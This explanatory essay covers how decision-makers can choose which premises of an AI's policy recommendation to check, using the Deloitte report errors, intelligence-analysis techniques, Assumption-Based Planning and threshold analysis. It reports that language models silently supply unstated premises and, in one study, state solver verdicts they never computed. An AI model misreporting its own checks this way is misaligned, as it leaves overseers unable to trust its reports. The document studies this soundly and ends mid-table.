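# Choosing which premises of an AI recommendation to check: sensitivity analysis and the value of information

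## What is there to check in an AI's recommendation?

Governments and companies now ask language models for advice on policy and strategy, such as whether to build a facility or how to change a rule. A recommendation's premises are the facts, estimates and assumptions it relies on, whether or not the AI stated them. A model can write a long report containing hundreds of premises in minutes, but the people who must decide take far longer to check them. Their verification budget is the time, money and expertise available for checking premises before the decision.

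The question of how to spend such a budget is older than AI. Decision analysts, who build explicit models of choices under uncertainty, use sensitivity analysis, the study of how a result changes when its inputs or assumptions change. They also calculate what a piece of information would be worth to the person deciding. Intelligence analysts use a procedure called the key assumptions check. Both professions look for load-bearing premises, which are premises that would change the recommendation if they were false. A flip is a change in which option the adviser recommends, caused by a change in one or more premises.

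### Kinds of premise, and who can check them

Suppose a government asks an AI whether to build an emergency gas reserve, and the AI recommends building one. The recommendation rests on four kinds of premise and an inference that joins them.

| Part of the advice | Example | What a check before the decision can do | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | One pipeline carries 40 per cent of the country's gas | Settle it, from records | An official with access to the data |
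| Numerical estimate | A supply cut would cost 10 billion euros | Settle the data and the arithmetic, but not the forecast | Economists, statisticians |
| Causal assumption | Gas from the reserve would keep factories running | Test it in part, against past shortages and engineering limits | Network engineers, industry specialists |
| Value judgment | A euro lost by a household counts the same as a euro lost by a factory | Bring it into the open | Ministers and the public they answer to |
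| Inference | The expected saving exceeds the cost, so the government should build | Redo it | An analyst who did not work on the advice |

Checking a recommendation involves both verification and judgment. Verifying a premise means comparing it with something outside the recommendation that settles the matter, such as a customs record or a court register, and two competent checkers should get the same answer. Other premises require judgment because no such record exists. For example, nobody can look up whether the chance of a supply cut is 30 per cent. Waiting does not help much either, since a single cut or a single quiet decade is compatible with both 30 per cent and 15. A checker can still verify how often cuts happened and whether the AI counted them correctly, and can ask people who know the gas market for their own figures. These steps may improve the estimate, but it remains a matter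 of opinion.

The minister can accept or reject a value judgment, but an economist cannot verify it. For example, an AI that adds up losses in euros is treating them as equally important no matter who bears them. The inference can also fail even when every premise is true. If the AI compared the reserve only with doing nothing, and a contract with a second supplier would have been cheaper, every line of the report could pass a check and the advice would still be bad.

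This is one reason why the number of errors is a poor guide to whether the advice is sound. Twenty wrong dates in a chapter on the history of gas supply do not change the advice, but one wrong figure for the damage that the reserve would prevent can reverse it. The direction of an error matters too. If the AI underestimated the cost of a supply cut, correcting the mistake strengthens the case for building the reserve. A checker who confirms fifty references in a row may still have learned nothing about the estimate on which the choice depends.

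### The Deloitte report of 2025

A dispute over this question arose in Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its 237-page Final Report in July 2025 under a contract worth A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told the Associated Press (2025) that he had found up to 20 errors in it, including references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal judge. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, which the department put at A$97,587.11.

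The report was not an AI's recommendation in the full sense. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte said its staff had used AI to analyse the IT system's code, with the client's consent, and later to shorten a summary of a court case and complete citations. Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models may well invent fewer references. If so, a larger share of the possible errors will be in the estimates and causal assumptions, where they are harder to spot.

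*Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports two opposite conclusions about the review. The department said that the substance of the review stood and that there were "no changes to the recommendations". Rudge said that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. Neither conclusion follows from the errors alone.

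Taken literally, the department's statement is about wording, and anyone with both versions can verify it by comparing them. That establishes little, since an author can leave a recommendation in place after its support has gone. The claim of interest is that the recommendations still follow from what remains. To show that, somebody would have to:

1. find the sentence that each false reference was there to support;
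2. establish whether that sentence is true on other evidence, because an invented source gives no reason to believe a claim but does not make the claim false;
3. list the findings and recommendations that use the sentences for which no other evidence turns up;
4. ask whether each recommendation survives without them, removing all of them together, since two supports can each be dispensable when the pair is not.

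Officials did a lot of checking, but mostly of a different kind. On 1 July 2025, three days before the date on the Final Report, a staff member at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems with footnotes and page layout. Nine were broken links and three were page numbers. None concerned whether a cited work existed. After the scandal broke, staff checked the references line by line in a spreadsheet, which the department later released. It covers 141 footnotes in the Final Report and 44 in a companion document, the Statement of Assurance. Staff marked each source "Accurate" or "Review required". More than forty entries for the Final Report were marked "Review required", about twice Rudge's count. They ranged from a source with a misspelt first name and the wrong publication year to a book that nobody ever wrote. Staff also missed an error.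 They marked an ombudsman's report "Review required" at footnote 79 but "Accurate" at footnote 85, although both footnotes cited it under the same wrong number.

The spreadsheet has columns for the source, the finding, notes and a link, but none for the claim the source supports or the recommendation that depends on that claim. So even a perfect version would have covered only part of the first step above.

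Correcting the references still took considerable work. Five weeks passed between a journalist's first query on 22 August and Deloitte's corrected version of 26 September, which Deloitte prepared by hand, without AI, according to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Karp (2025) then reported new citation errors in that version, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the document again in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). References are about the easiest part of a report to verify, and nobody could have given the same attention to every estimate, interview and line of code before the government had to act.

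The department's statement is plausible for the recommendations about the IT system. Both versions of the report described poor documentation and undetected system defects. Evidence for such findings comes from code, internal papers and interviews, so an invented law book does not undermine them. Rudge himself called the citations of his colleagues' work "tokens of legitimacy", and if he is right, those citations never supported anything in the report. Deloitte's corrections also suggest this. Six footnotes had cited different pages of a nonexistent book attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and Deloitte replaced all six with a single real chapter that she co-wrote, without page numbers. It is hard to believe that the six original sentences were based on that chapter.

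One footnote did lead to a dispute over the right question, whether the source supports the recommendation. The report's recommendation for an overarching system development strategy cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under a wrong title. The academic who had contacted the press objected that the real article argues against the sort of rigid welfare conditions that the citation seemed to endorse. Deloitte replied that Carney was criticising inflexible, one-size-fits-all systems, and that a modular design would allow for human review. The department's spreadsheet entry for the footnote is only "Unable to locate article".

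Rudge thought the invented quotation worse than the false references because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was complying with the law. The quotation appeared in a passage on *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on the earlier automated welfare debt scheme known as "robo-debt", and concerned the evidence an official needs before deciding that a person owes money. On 22 August Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. On 26 September it conceded that the summary of the case in the body of the report had also contained errors, but again said that no finding or recommendation was affected. Deloitte listed the corrections in this second letter but did not identify which findings on legality had used the case, or what other authority would support them. The findings may have other support. The Commonwealth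 Ombudsman had separately concluded that the government had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' income support under one provision of the framework, so the broad concern about legality did not depend on Deloitte's report. But the assurance came from the firm that wrote the report, and on 8 September, after the first assurance, a deputy secretary of the department had warned that the errors risked undermining the analysis and recommendations.

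The code analysis is more likely than any footnote to be a premise that the conclusions depend on. If the AI tool misread the code, the findings about system defects could be wrong, and counting bad references would not reveal the error.

### When the error is in a number

False references have turned up in other government reports from the same firm. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described fake studies under real researchers' names in a Canadian province's report on its shortage of nurses and doctors. A case from Western Australia in October 2026 also involved wrong sums. Deloitte had used AI to help gather and summarise research for its cost-benefit analysis of merging three Perth universities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, two costs of a merger between Curtin University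 and the University of Western Australia came to A$659 million, but the report gave A$399 million. The state government said it had been told the errors did not change the findings.

Rough arithmetic shows how that could be true. Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026) gives the headline result that benefits would be about sixteen times costs. Suppose that ratio applied to the Curtin merger and that A$399 million was its whole cost. Correcting the sum would add A$260 million to the cost and lower the ratio to a little under ten. Benefits would still far exceed costs, so the error would not be load-bearing.

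That reasoning takes the benefits for granted, but critics disputed them. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reports that the head of Murdoch University, which faced a forced merger, attacked some of the projected benefits, and that other critics complained of flawed assumptions and "nice round numbers". The university head had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) noted that analyses of earlier mergers also cast doubt on the benefits. A checker with one week would have done better to examine how the consultants estimated the benefits than to add up the appendix again.

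### The gas reserve in numbers

The invented gas reserve is a cost-benefit analysis small enough to take apart completely. The AI's advice to build comes from one formula:

Net benefit = p × L × r − C

Here p is the chance of a supply cut, which the AI puts at 0.30. L is the loss that a cut would cause, 10 billion euros. The reserve would prevent a share r of that loss, 0.60, and it would cost C, 1.2 billion euros. The expected loss without a reserve is 0.30 × 10 = 3 billion euros. The reserve prevents 60 per cent of it, or 1.8 billion. After subtracting the cost:

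0.30 × 10 × 0.60 − 1.2 = +0.6 billion euros

The result is positive, so the AI recommends building.

Some of the four numbers are much easier to check than others. The government can come close to verifying C by asking construction firms for binding quotes. L is a forecast, but economists can compare it with the losses in past shortages. The value of r depends on the causal assumption that the gas would reach the users who need it in time, and engineers can test part of that on the existing network. The government can check p only against past frequencies and the opinions of people who follow the suppliers. The formula also depends on premises that have no symbol. One is that the only alternative is to do nothing, with a net benefit of zero. Another is that an uncertain saving of 1.8 billion euros is worth exactly as much as a certain one, which a finance minister might dispute.

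## How are the assumptions behind a recommendation found?

The formula for the gas reserve is one line long, so the premises it left out were easy to spot. An AI's 200-page report may rest on dozens of unwritten premises, and even people who read all of it will mostly notice the written ones. Experts also miss unwritten premises in their own work. Before the 2003 Iraq war, US intelligence analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", according to an official commission quoted in a study of intelligence analysis by RAND, a US policy research institute. Intelligence analysts and military planners have each developed a procedure for finding unwritten premises. Both start from a finished judgment or plan, which is also what an AI produces.

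### The key assumptions check

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) is a manual of structured analytic techniques, the family of step-by-step methods that intelligence analysts learn as a defence against their own habits of mind. The key assumptions check is one of these techniques. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary, divides it into four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where the whole team can see it.
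2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that must be true, and ask what information would show each of them to be false.

During the challenge, analysts ask how confident they are in a premise and why, what events could undermine it, and whether it was truer in the past than it is now. These questions help find vulnerable premises, those that could plausibly be false or become false in the period that matters. Analysts also ask whether the judgment would change much if the premise proved wrong. If it would, the premise is load-bearing.

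Long reports often contain several versions of their own advice, such as "build a reserve", "build a reserve of this size by 2030" and "consider building a reserve". These versions depend on different premises, so the team first has to settle on one version before it can list them.

When a premise is a number, the claim that "must be true" may be weaker than the stated figure. The advice to build the gas reserve requires the chance of a supply cut to be high enough, not exactly 30 per cent, so the list should contain this weaker claim. If a checker shows that the true figure is 28 per cent, the AI's estimate was wrong but its advice does not change.

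The standard example is the Washington sniper. In October 2002 somebody shot and killed ten people in and around the US capital. Investigators started with the idea of a single white man with military training who drove a white van. The example splits this profile into five premises:

| Premise | Verdict in the example | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
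| He acts alone | Highly likely but not certain | False: he had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, but ruling out others is risky | False: he was black |
| He has military training | Possible, but no reason to exclude people without it | True: John Allen Muhammad had served in the army |
| He drives a white van | A credible witness, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans | False: he drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

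Three of the five premises were false, and the police could not have learned from the check which three. "Male" and "acts alone" received the same rating, though only one of them was true. The check would have helped by changing how the police used the profile. A guess that the sniper drives a white van does little harm if officers only use it to choose which vehicles to search first, but it does a lot of harm if they wave other cars through because of it. The premise about military training was correct, but it would still have been a bad reason to rule out a suspect who had never been a soldier.

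Splitting the profile into premises also shows how unlikely it was that the whole profile was true. Suppose the police had thought the five premises were 95, 90, 75, 50 and 50 per cent likely, and independent of each other. The chance that all five were true would have been 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.50, or about 16 per cent. A recommendation that needs many premises to be true can likewise be unsafe, even if each premise is fairly safe.

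The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because its author already knew who the sniper was when rating the premises. It was easier to see that the premise about race should be questioned after the arrest than before it.

### Linchpins, counter-assumptions and critical evidence

The CIA had been teaching a version of this idea since the 1990s. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analytical directorate from 1993 to 1996, reviewed papers it had already published. According to the CIA analyst Jack Davis's introduction to Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, MacEachin concluded that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers contained no discernible argument for their judgments, and that another third made poor arguments. His remedy was "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state the drivers, meaning the variables that would decide the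 outcome, and the linchpins, meaning their assumptions about those drivers. In the gas reserve example, the supplier's behaviour is a driver, and the linchpin is the assumption that a cut has a 30 per cent chance.

One of MacEachin's predecessors, Robert Gates, had tried to raise standards by reviewing almost every paper himself and sending back the weak ones. According to Davis, analysts became more careful about their evidence but also wasted a lot of effort because they had no guidelines on how to meet the new standard. MacEachin set up workshops and a course, which nearly all the directorate's analysts and managers attended in 1996 and 1997.

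MacEachin's foreword to the same book describes the failure he had in mind. Experts built logically valid forecasts on plausible premises. Almost everybody agreed with the forecasts, but they were completely wrong because one premise was false. Often that premise came from the experts' own model of the situation rather than from observation, and sometimes the agency had information that should have made them doubt it. A reviewer who looked only for faulty logic would have passed such a forecast, and would also pass a well-argued AI report with the same defect.

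Business strategists worked on this problem earlier. *Assumptional Analysis* (1979) proposed a systematic way to find the assumptions behind a strategy, analyse their effect and challenge them. It built on the "dialectical" planning of C. West Churchman and Richard Mason, in which planners confront a plan with a rival that rests on opposing assumptions. A short guide, *Assumption Surfacing*, describes a similar exercise that one person can do. The person takes a choice already made, lists the assumptions that make it look best and writes a counter-assumption beside each, then deletes every pair for which the choice would be much the same whichever of the two were true.

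A counter-assumption can be more specific than a plain negation. The negation of "the supplier will not react to the reserve" is that the supplier will react somehow, which is too vague to assess. An analyst can instead put a specific reaction into the formula, such as "the supplier will stop threatening cuts, because they would no longer hurt."

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the items of evidence down the side, and marks how well each item fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. In a later step, the analyst considers how much that result depends on a few critical items and what would follow if they were wrong, misleading or open to another reading, then rechecks them.

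Heuer's step catches weaknesses that a list of assumptions can miss, because the weak item may be an explicit piece of evidence. Suppose the AI got its 30 per cent by finding that three of ten comparable countries had suffered a supply cut within a decade. One of those countries might appear only once in the report, in a footnote. If its supply cut was really storm damage, the estimate drops to 20 per cent and the reserve's expected gain disappears.

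### Assumption-Based Planning

Intelligence analysts mostly judge what is true or what will happen. A recommendation to build something also contains actions, and RAND developed a method for plans of that sort. Its work began in 1987, when it helped the US Army with a plan that looked 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. Identify the plan's important assumptions.
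2. Find the ones that are vulnerable.
3. Define signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption holds.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails.

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as any claim about the future on which the plan relies, however solid it looks. This is broader than the usual military definition. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes US joint doctrine, which defines a fact as information known to be true and an assumption as something planners suppose in the absence of facts. Under this definition, a planner who mistakes an estimate for a fact will leave it off the list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues count the claim that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks as an assumption because somebody arrived at the figure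 by indirect measurement, even though it looks like a fact. Their broad definition suits AI reports because a model can write an estimate such as "a supply cut would cost 10 billion euros" in the same tone as a fact such as "the pipeline opened in 1998".

In this method, an assumption is important if negating it would significantly change the plan. This is close to the definition of a load-bearing premise, and Dewar later adopted the term "load-bearing". The results can be surprising. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other countries, and it had spent a lot of money preparing to do so. But this assumption was not important by the test, because the Army would operate in the same way if it had to fight alone in some conflict. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the concept of operations made little sense without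 them.

RAND's researchers read the Army's documents, talked to the people who had written them and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. Dewar and colleagues later looked back at a sample of nine and thought that only the implicit ones were arguably important. That was an opinion about one plan, but it is easy to believe, because planners have usually thought about the assumptions they write down.

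Planners test whether an assumption is vulnerable separately from whether it is load-bearing. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the difference with a plan for dinner for two. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. To test vulnerability, planners first set a time horizon, since almost any assumption will fail eventually. They then look for plausible changes within that horizon that are relevant to the organisation, and ask whether any of them would break the assumption.

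Planners at this stage need to consider what could happen, but they easily slide into predicting what will. RAND used an exercise to prevent this in the Army project. Sixteen experts imagined that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to say what the Army's role now was, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Over three rounds they saw one another's questions and revised their own, and fourteen of them finished. The questions showed which changes the experts thought both possible and relevant. An energy official who had slept for ten years might ask "Do our factories still burn gas?" or "Is the supplier still in business with us?" before saying whether the country needs a reserve, and each of these questions points to a premise of the AI's advice.

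Dewar and colleagues recommend using one group of people to find a plan's assumptions and another to consider how those assumptions could fail. The first task takes detailed knowledge of the organisation, but outsiders may be better at the second.

If the list grows too long, planners can rank the entries by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. But Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting the list early. For decades American planners assumed that the Army would keep large forces in Europe. The disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the less plausible ways for that to change, so an impatient planner would have deleted it.

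Ten assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different combinations, so Dewar and colleagues examine failures one at a time and make exceptions only for combinations that clearly need attention. This can miss premises that change the recommendation only when they fail together. Suppose the AI estimates a loss of 10 billion euros on the premises that neighbouring countries would send no gas and that factories could not switch to oil. If only one premise is false, the loss falls to 7.5 billion and the net benefit of the reserve is 0.30 × 7.5 × 0.60 − 1.2 = +0.15 billion, so the government should still build it. If both are false, the loss falls to 5 billion and the net benefit is 0.30 × 5 × 0.60 − 1.2 = −0.3 billion, so it should not. Someone testing each premise separately would therefore conclude that neither is load-bearing. A sensible exception would cover premises that affect the same number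 in the same direction.

### How to find a premise that nobody wrote down

The most useful technique is to rewrite the plan so that each action is paired with the assumption behind it. Strategic plans usually describe the world in one part and the organisation's actions in another, which hides the connections between them. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, rearranged a later Army concept into pairs of the form "we assume this, therefore we will do that". Some actions had no assumption to pair with. Organisations rarely act without a reason, so each of these actions pointed to an unstated belief. They also found assumptions with no action attached, which meant that the Army still had decisions to make.

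They sent their list to Army planners, who rated the assumptions and added many of their own. The weakest assumption was that well-trained combat troops could move to other kinds of mission if they had enough time and extra training. The Army already knew about this problem, so the exercise mostly confirmed an existing doubt.

Suppose the AI's plan for the gas reserve says that the government should put it next to the main port but gives no reason. An official who asks what would have to be true about the future for this to be the right place can find two premises: gas would still arrive by ship during a crisis, and whatever stopped the pipeline would not affect the port. The official might accept the first premise but doubt the second.

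The wording of a plan can also reveal its assumptions. Dewar and colleagues look at statements of what the organisation will do, and prefer those that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" implies beliefs about the enemy, because an army could reasonably do the opposite. "We will produce the best soldiers" implies hardly anything, because no army aims to produce bad ones. A blog summary of Dewar's book, *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), suggests searching for "will", which tends to mark beliefs about the world, and "must", which tends to mark beliefs about the planner's own abilities and limits. Searching an AI's report this way takes seconds, but it cannot find unstated premises.

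Another technique is to show the list to somebody new. Dewar suggests telling that person that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the team could think of, because readers then enjoy adding an obvious one that the team missed. He also warns that a plan can create assumptions that were not part of the original problem. A company that responds to a competitor by rebuilding its factories may then depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, and its planners may be too absorbed in the new factories to notice.

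In his best anecdote, a manufacturer's plans all appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. When the consultants pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was surprised and then agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

### What the gas formula leaves out

Both methods work on the gas reserve. The judgment to write down is that the government should build, because the expected saving exceeds the cost. The key assumptions check asks what else must be true, and Assumption-Based Planning asks whether the plan would change if it were not. Together they produce a list like this one:

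| Unstated premise | What happens to the advice if it is false | How vulnerable it is |
|---|---|---|
| The only alternative is to do nothing | It flips if another option does better | Very: a second supplier may be available today |
| The supplier will not react to the reserve | It could become stronger or weaker | Very, and hard to predict |
| No cut will come before the reserve is full | The government pays for the reserve and suffers the loss anyway | Quite: construction takes years |
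| Companies will keep their own gas stocks | Public gas replaces private gas, so the reserve saves less | Quite: storage costs them money |
| Factories will need as much gas in ten years as now | A cut does less damage, so the reserve saves less | Quite: some may switch to electricity |
| The country may keep the gas for its own users | Neighbours take a share, so the reserve saves less | Unclear until a lawyer reads the treaties |
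| There will be at most one cut | The reserve is useful more than once, and the advice stands | Quite, but the premise is not load-bearing |

The premise about alternatives is worth checking first. Suppose a contract with a second supplier would cost 0.4 billion euros and prevent 40 per cent of the loss. Its net benefit would be 0.30 × 10 × 0.40 − 0.4 = +0.8 billion euros, more than the reserve's 0.6 billion, so the advice would change. Checking the premise may take one phone call to the other supplier.

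The assumption about the supplier's reaction is harder to find because the formula uses the same chance of a cut with and without the reserve. If a full reserve made cuts pointless and halved their probability to 15 per cent, the expected loss with the reserve would be 0.15 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.6 billion euros, compared with 3 billion without it. The reserve would then save 2.4 billion, for a net benefit of 1.2 billion, twice the AI's figure. But a supplier that wanted to use gas as a weapon could instead act early, while the tanks were still empty. An analyst who asked only whether the supplier would react might miss that these two reactions have opposite effects on the advice.

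The reaction of domestic companies is less dramatic but may matter as much. If they sold their own stockpiles because the government now had a reserve, the share of the loss that the reserve prevented might fall from 60 to 35 per cent. The net benefit would then be 0.30 × 10 × 0.35 − 1.2 = −0.15 billion euros. Government officials could ask the companies what they intend to do, or require them by law to keep their stockpiles.

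### Can a language model make the list?

One way to find unstated premises is to ask a language model for them, since it can read a long report in minutes. Scott Roberts tried this in 2025 with a company's report on North Korean IT workers, according to *Key Assumptions Check*. His program cut the document into pieces, asked GPT-4 for the assumptions in each piece and merged the answers into a list of about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". The model was good at spotting assumptions but often overlooked evidence for them in other parts of the report. Current models can read such a document whole, so this weakness may have shrunk. The trial covered a single report, and without an agreed list of that report's actual premises, there is no way to tell how many the model missed.

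Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, ran a more exact test on confidentiality agreements. They gave five models a passage from a contract and a statement about it, and asked whether the passage guaranteed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They used a strict standard: a passage guarantees a statement only if the passage cannot be true while the statement is false. An unstated premise is then anything one must add to the passage to make it guarantee the statement.

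One passage, for instance, lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement to be judged is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those in the agreement. This follows only with the extra premise that the agreement defines the purpose of the disclosure, though many readers would say that it follows from the passage alone. When Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing collection of such examples by the strict standard, 89 of them changed from "guaranteed" or "contradicted" to "neither".

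The models tended to supply the missing premise without mentioning it. Working from plain text, they sometimes said that a passage guaranteed a statement when it did not. The rate of this mistake ranged from 12 per cent of all examples for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 30 per cent for the small Llama-3.1-8B, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 per cent. Every model made it more often than the opposite mistake of rejecting a statement that the passage did guarantee.

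Wang and colleagues then told the models to translate the text into formal logic and write out the assumptions they were using. The logic solver Z3 worked out what followed. The rate of false guarantees fell for all five models, to between 1 and 13 per cent. But with four of the five, the solver now rejected valid statements in 15 to 27 per cent of examples, partly because the translation lacked a premise that the inference needed, and sometimes because the code was faulty. The models also invented premises. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract.

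The study also had models report a verdict as if they had run the solver. Each of the five gave a verdict that differed from the solver's in at least 15 per cent of cases. So a model's assurance that a formal check found no missing premise means little unless somebody runs the program.

Some of these models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Contract clauses also differ from policy advice, which almost never follows from its premises with logical certainty. Even people find the task hard, and two annotators trained in formal reasoning agreed on only 81 per cent of examples. The tendency to fill gaps silently still matters, because a model may use an unsupported premise when it writes the recommendation and then fail to notice the same premise when it reviews the text.

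A checker can deal with an invented premise in a few minutes by asking whether the advice would change if the premise were false, and dropping it if not, but a missing premise can ruin the decision. A model is therefore a reasonable source of candidate premises, especially if several different models and a few people who know the gas market add to the list, but a poor way to tell whether the list is complete.

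Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to spare a lawyer from reading everything the model assumed. The solver would find the smallest set of extra premises that changes the verdict from "neither" to "guaranteed" or "contradicted", and the lawyer would decide whether to accept those premises. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, and it would carry over only to the parts of a recommendation that somebody can write in formal logic.

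### When nobody can check the premise

Some load-bearing premises cannot be checked. The government cannot find out, however much it spends, whether the gas supplier will quarrel with it in six years. The last three steps of Assumption-Based Planning are for such cases, and they leave part of the work until after the decision.

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A hostile speech by the supplier's president is a poor signpost for the gas reserve, since speeches are easy to make. A new pipeline from the supplier's gas fields to another customer is a much better one, because it costs billions and makes a cut less damaging to the supplier. The planners also have to decide who will watch for signposts, because energy officials may never hear about a construction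 contract that the foreign ministry has known about for months.

The 1993 report gives an example from the gas industry, taken from a book by the planner Peter Schwartz. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a platform for the Troll gas field that would cost billions of dollars. The project was based on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. High prices depended in turn on an informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35 per cent of their gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Nobody could verify in advance whether the agreement would last, so Shell's planners asked what would have to happen before it broke down. They concluded that the Soviet Union would first need major economic reform, and they identified people who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev made his chief economic adviser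 in 1985.

Shell acted before that signpost appeared. It worked harder to cut the cost of the platform, and it avoided buying other oil companies while prices were high. When oil prices collapsed, it could buy reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. These were hedging actions, which prepare an organisation for the failure of an assumption without trying to prevent it. Dewar and colleagues admit that Schwartz gave no details of how Shell later responded to events in the Soviet Union, and they presumed that it followed its plan.

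Shaping actions are meant to influence whether the assumption holds. The government could offer the gas supplier a share in the country's distribution network, so that a cut would cost the supplier money too. To hedge, it could equip power stations to burn oil. The reserve is itself a hedge in case an older assumption, that the gas will keep flowing, fails. If the government doubts the AI's 30 per cent figure, it might build half the storage now and secure the land for the rest.

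Taking every such action at once would be expensive. To decide which can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning before the assumption fails, and whether it will come early enough for the action to work. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the action would still help after the failure. A signpost that appears three months before a cut would be too late to start a reserve that takes four years to build, but it might leave enough time to make an agreement to share gas with a neighbour if lawyers have already drafted it. Falling demand from factories would be visible for years, so the government could postpone the second half of the storage until it knows more.

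Hedging can also weaken shaping. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. Standing still and looking fierce is the right shaping action, but hedging by stepping back to get a head start may provoke the attack. The government would face a similar problem if it opened talks with a second supplier while trying to reassure the first. It might have to hold those talks in secret, or delay them until the first supplier's behaviour got worse.

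## Which changes in an estimate would reverse the recommendation?

Analysts use threshold analysis to find out how wrong an estimate would have to be to reverse a recommendation. They hold the other estimates at the AI's figures and solve for the value at which two options are equally good. Crossing this threshold reverses the recommendation, so they then ask whether the true value could plausibly lie on the other side.

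Building the reserve and doing nothing are equally good when p × L × r = C. The threshold for the chance of a supply cut is therefore 1.2 ÷ (10 × 0.60) = 0.20, and the same equation gives the other three:

| Estimate | AI's figure | Threshold | Change that flips the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut, p | 0.30 | 0.20 | A fall of one third |
| Loss from a cut, L | 10 billion euros | 6.67 billion | A fall of one third |
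| Share of the loss prevented, r | 0.60 | 0.40 | A fall of one third |
| Cost of the reserve, C | 1.2 billion euros | 1.8 billion | A rise of one half |

The first three estimates have the same margin because the formula multiplies them together, so which one to check depends on how uncertain each of them is. If construction firms have signed binding quotes for 1.2 billion euros, the cost is unlikely to reach 1.8 billion. The chance of a cut is much less certain. Suppose again that the AI got its 30 per cent from three cuts in ten comparable countries. If the true chance were 20 per cent, ten countries would still produce three or more cuts about a third of the time.

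Experts often find it easier to say which side of a threshold a number is on than to estimate it. An engineer who cannot say whether the reserve would prevent 55 or 65 per cent of the loss may still be sure that it would prevent more than 40.

A threshold also depends on which options are available. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Probabilistic Parameter Threshold Analysis* (Pieters, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a value at which two options tie and no third option is better. Suppose the government can also sign the contract with a second supplier, which costs 0.4 billion euros and prevents 40 per cent of the loss. At p = 0.20 the reserve and doing nothing still tie at zero, but the contract has a net benefit of 0.20 × 10 × 0.40 − 0.4 = +0.4 billion, so 0.20 is no longer a threshold. The new thresholds are 0.10 and 0.40. The government should do nothing below 0.10, sign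 the contract between 0.10 and 0.40, and build the reserve above 0.40. An official would waste a month by spending it on finding out whether the chance of a cut is 20 or 30 per cent, because the contract is the best choice in both cases.

### Tornado diagrams

Changing one input at a time is called one-way sensitivity analysis, and analysts usually show the results in a tornado diagram. Each input has a horizontal bar that runs from the net benefit at its lowest plausible value to the net benefit at its highest. The longest bar goes at the top and the shortest at the bottom, so the chart looks like a funnel. A vertical line marks the point of indifference, where the two options are equally good. For a choice between the reserve and doing nothing, this line is at zero.

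Suppose experts gave these ranges for the gas reserve:

| Estimate | Plausible range | Net benefit, billion euros | Length of bar | Crosses zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 7 to 16 billion euros | +0.06 to +1.68 | 1.62 | No |
| p | 0.15 to 0.40 | −0.30 to +1.20 | 1.50 | Yes |
| r | 0.35 to 0.70 | −0.15 to +0.90 | 1.05 | Yes |
| C | 1.1 to 1.4 billion euros | +0.40 to +0.70 | 0.30 | No |

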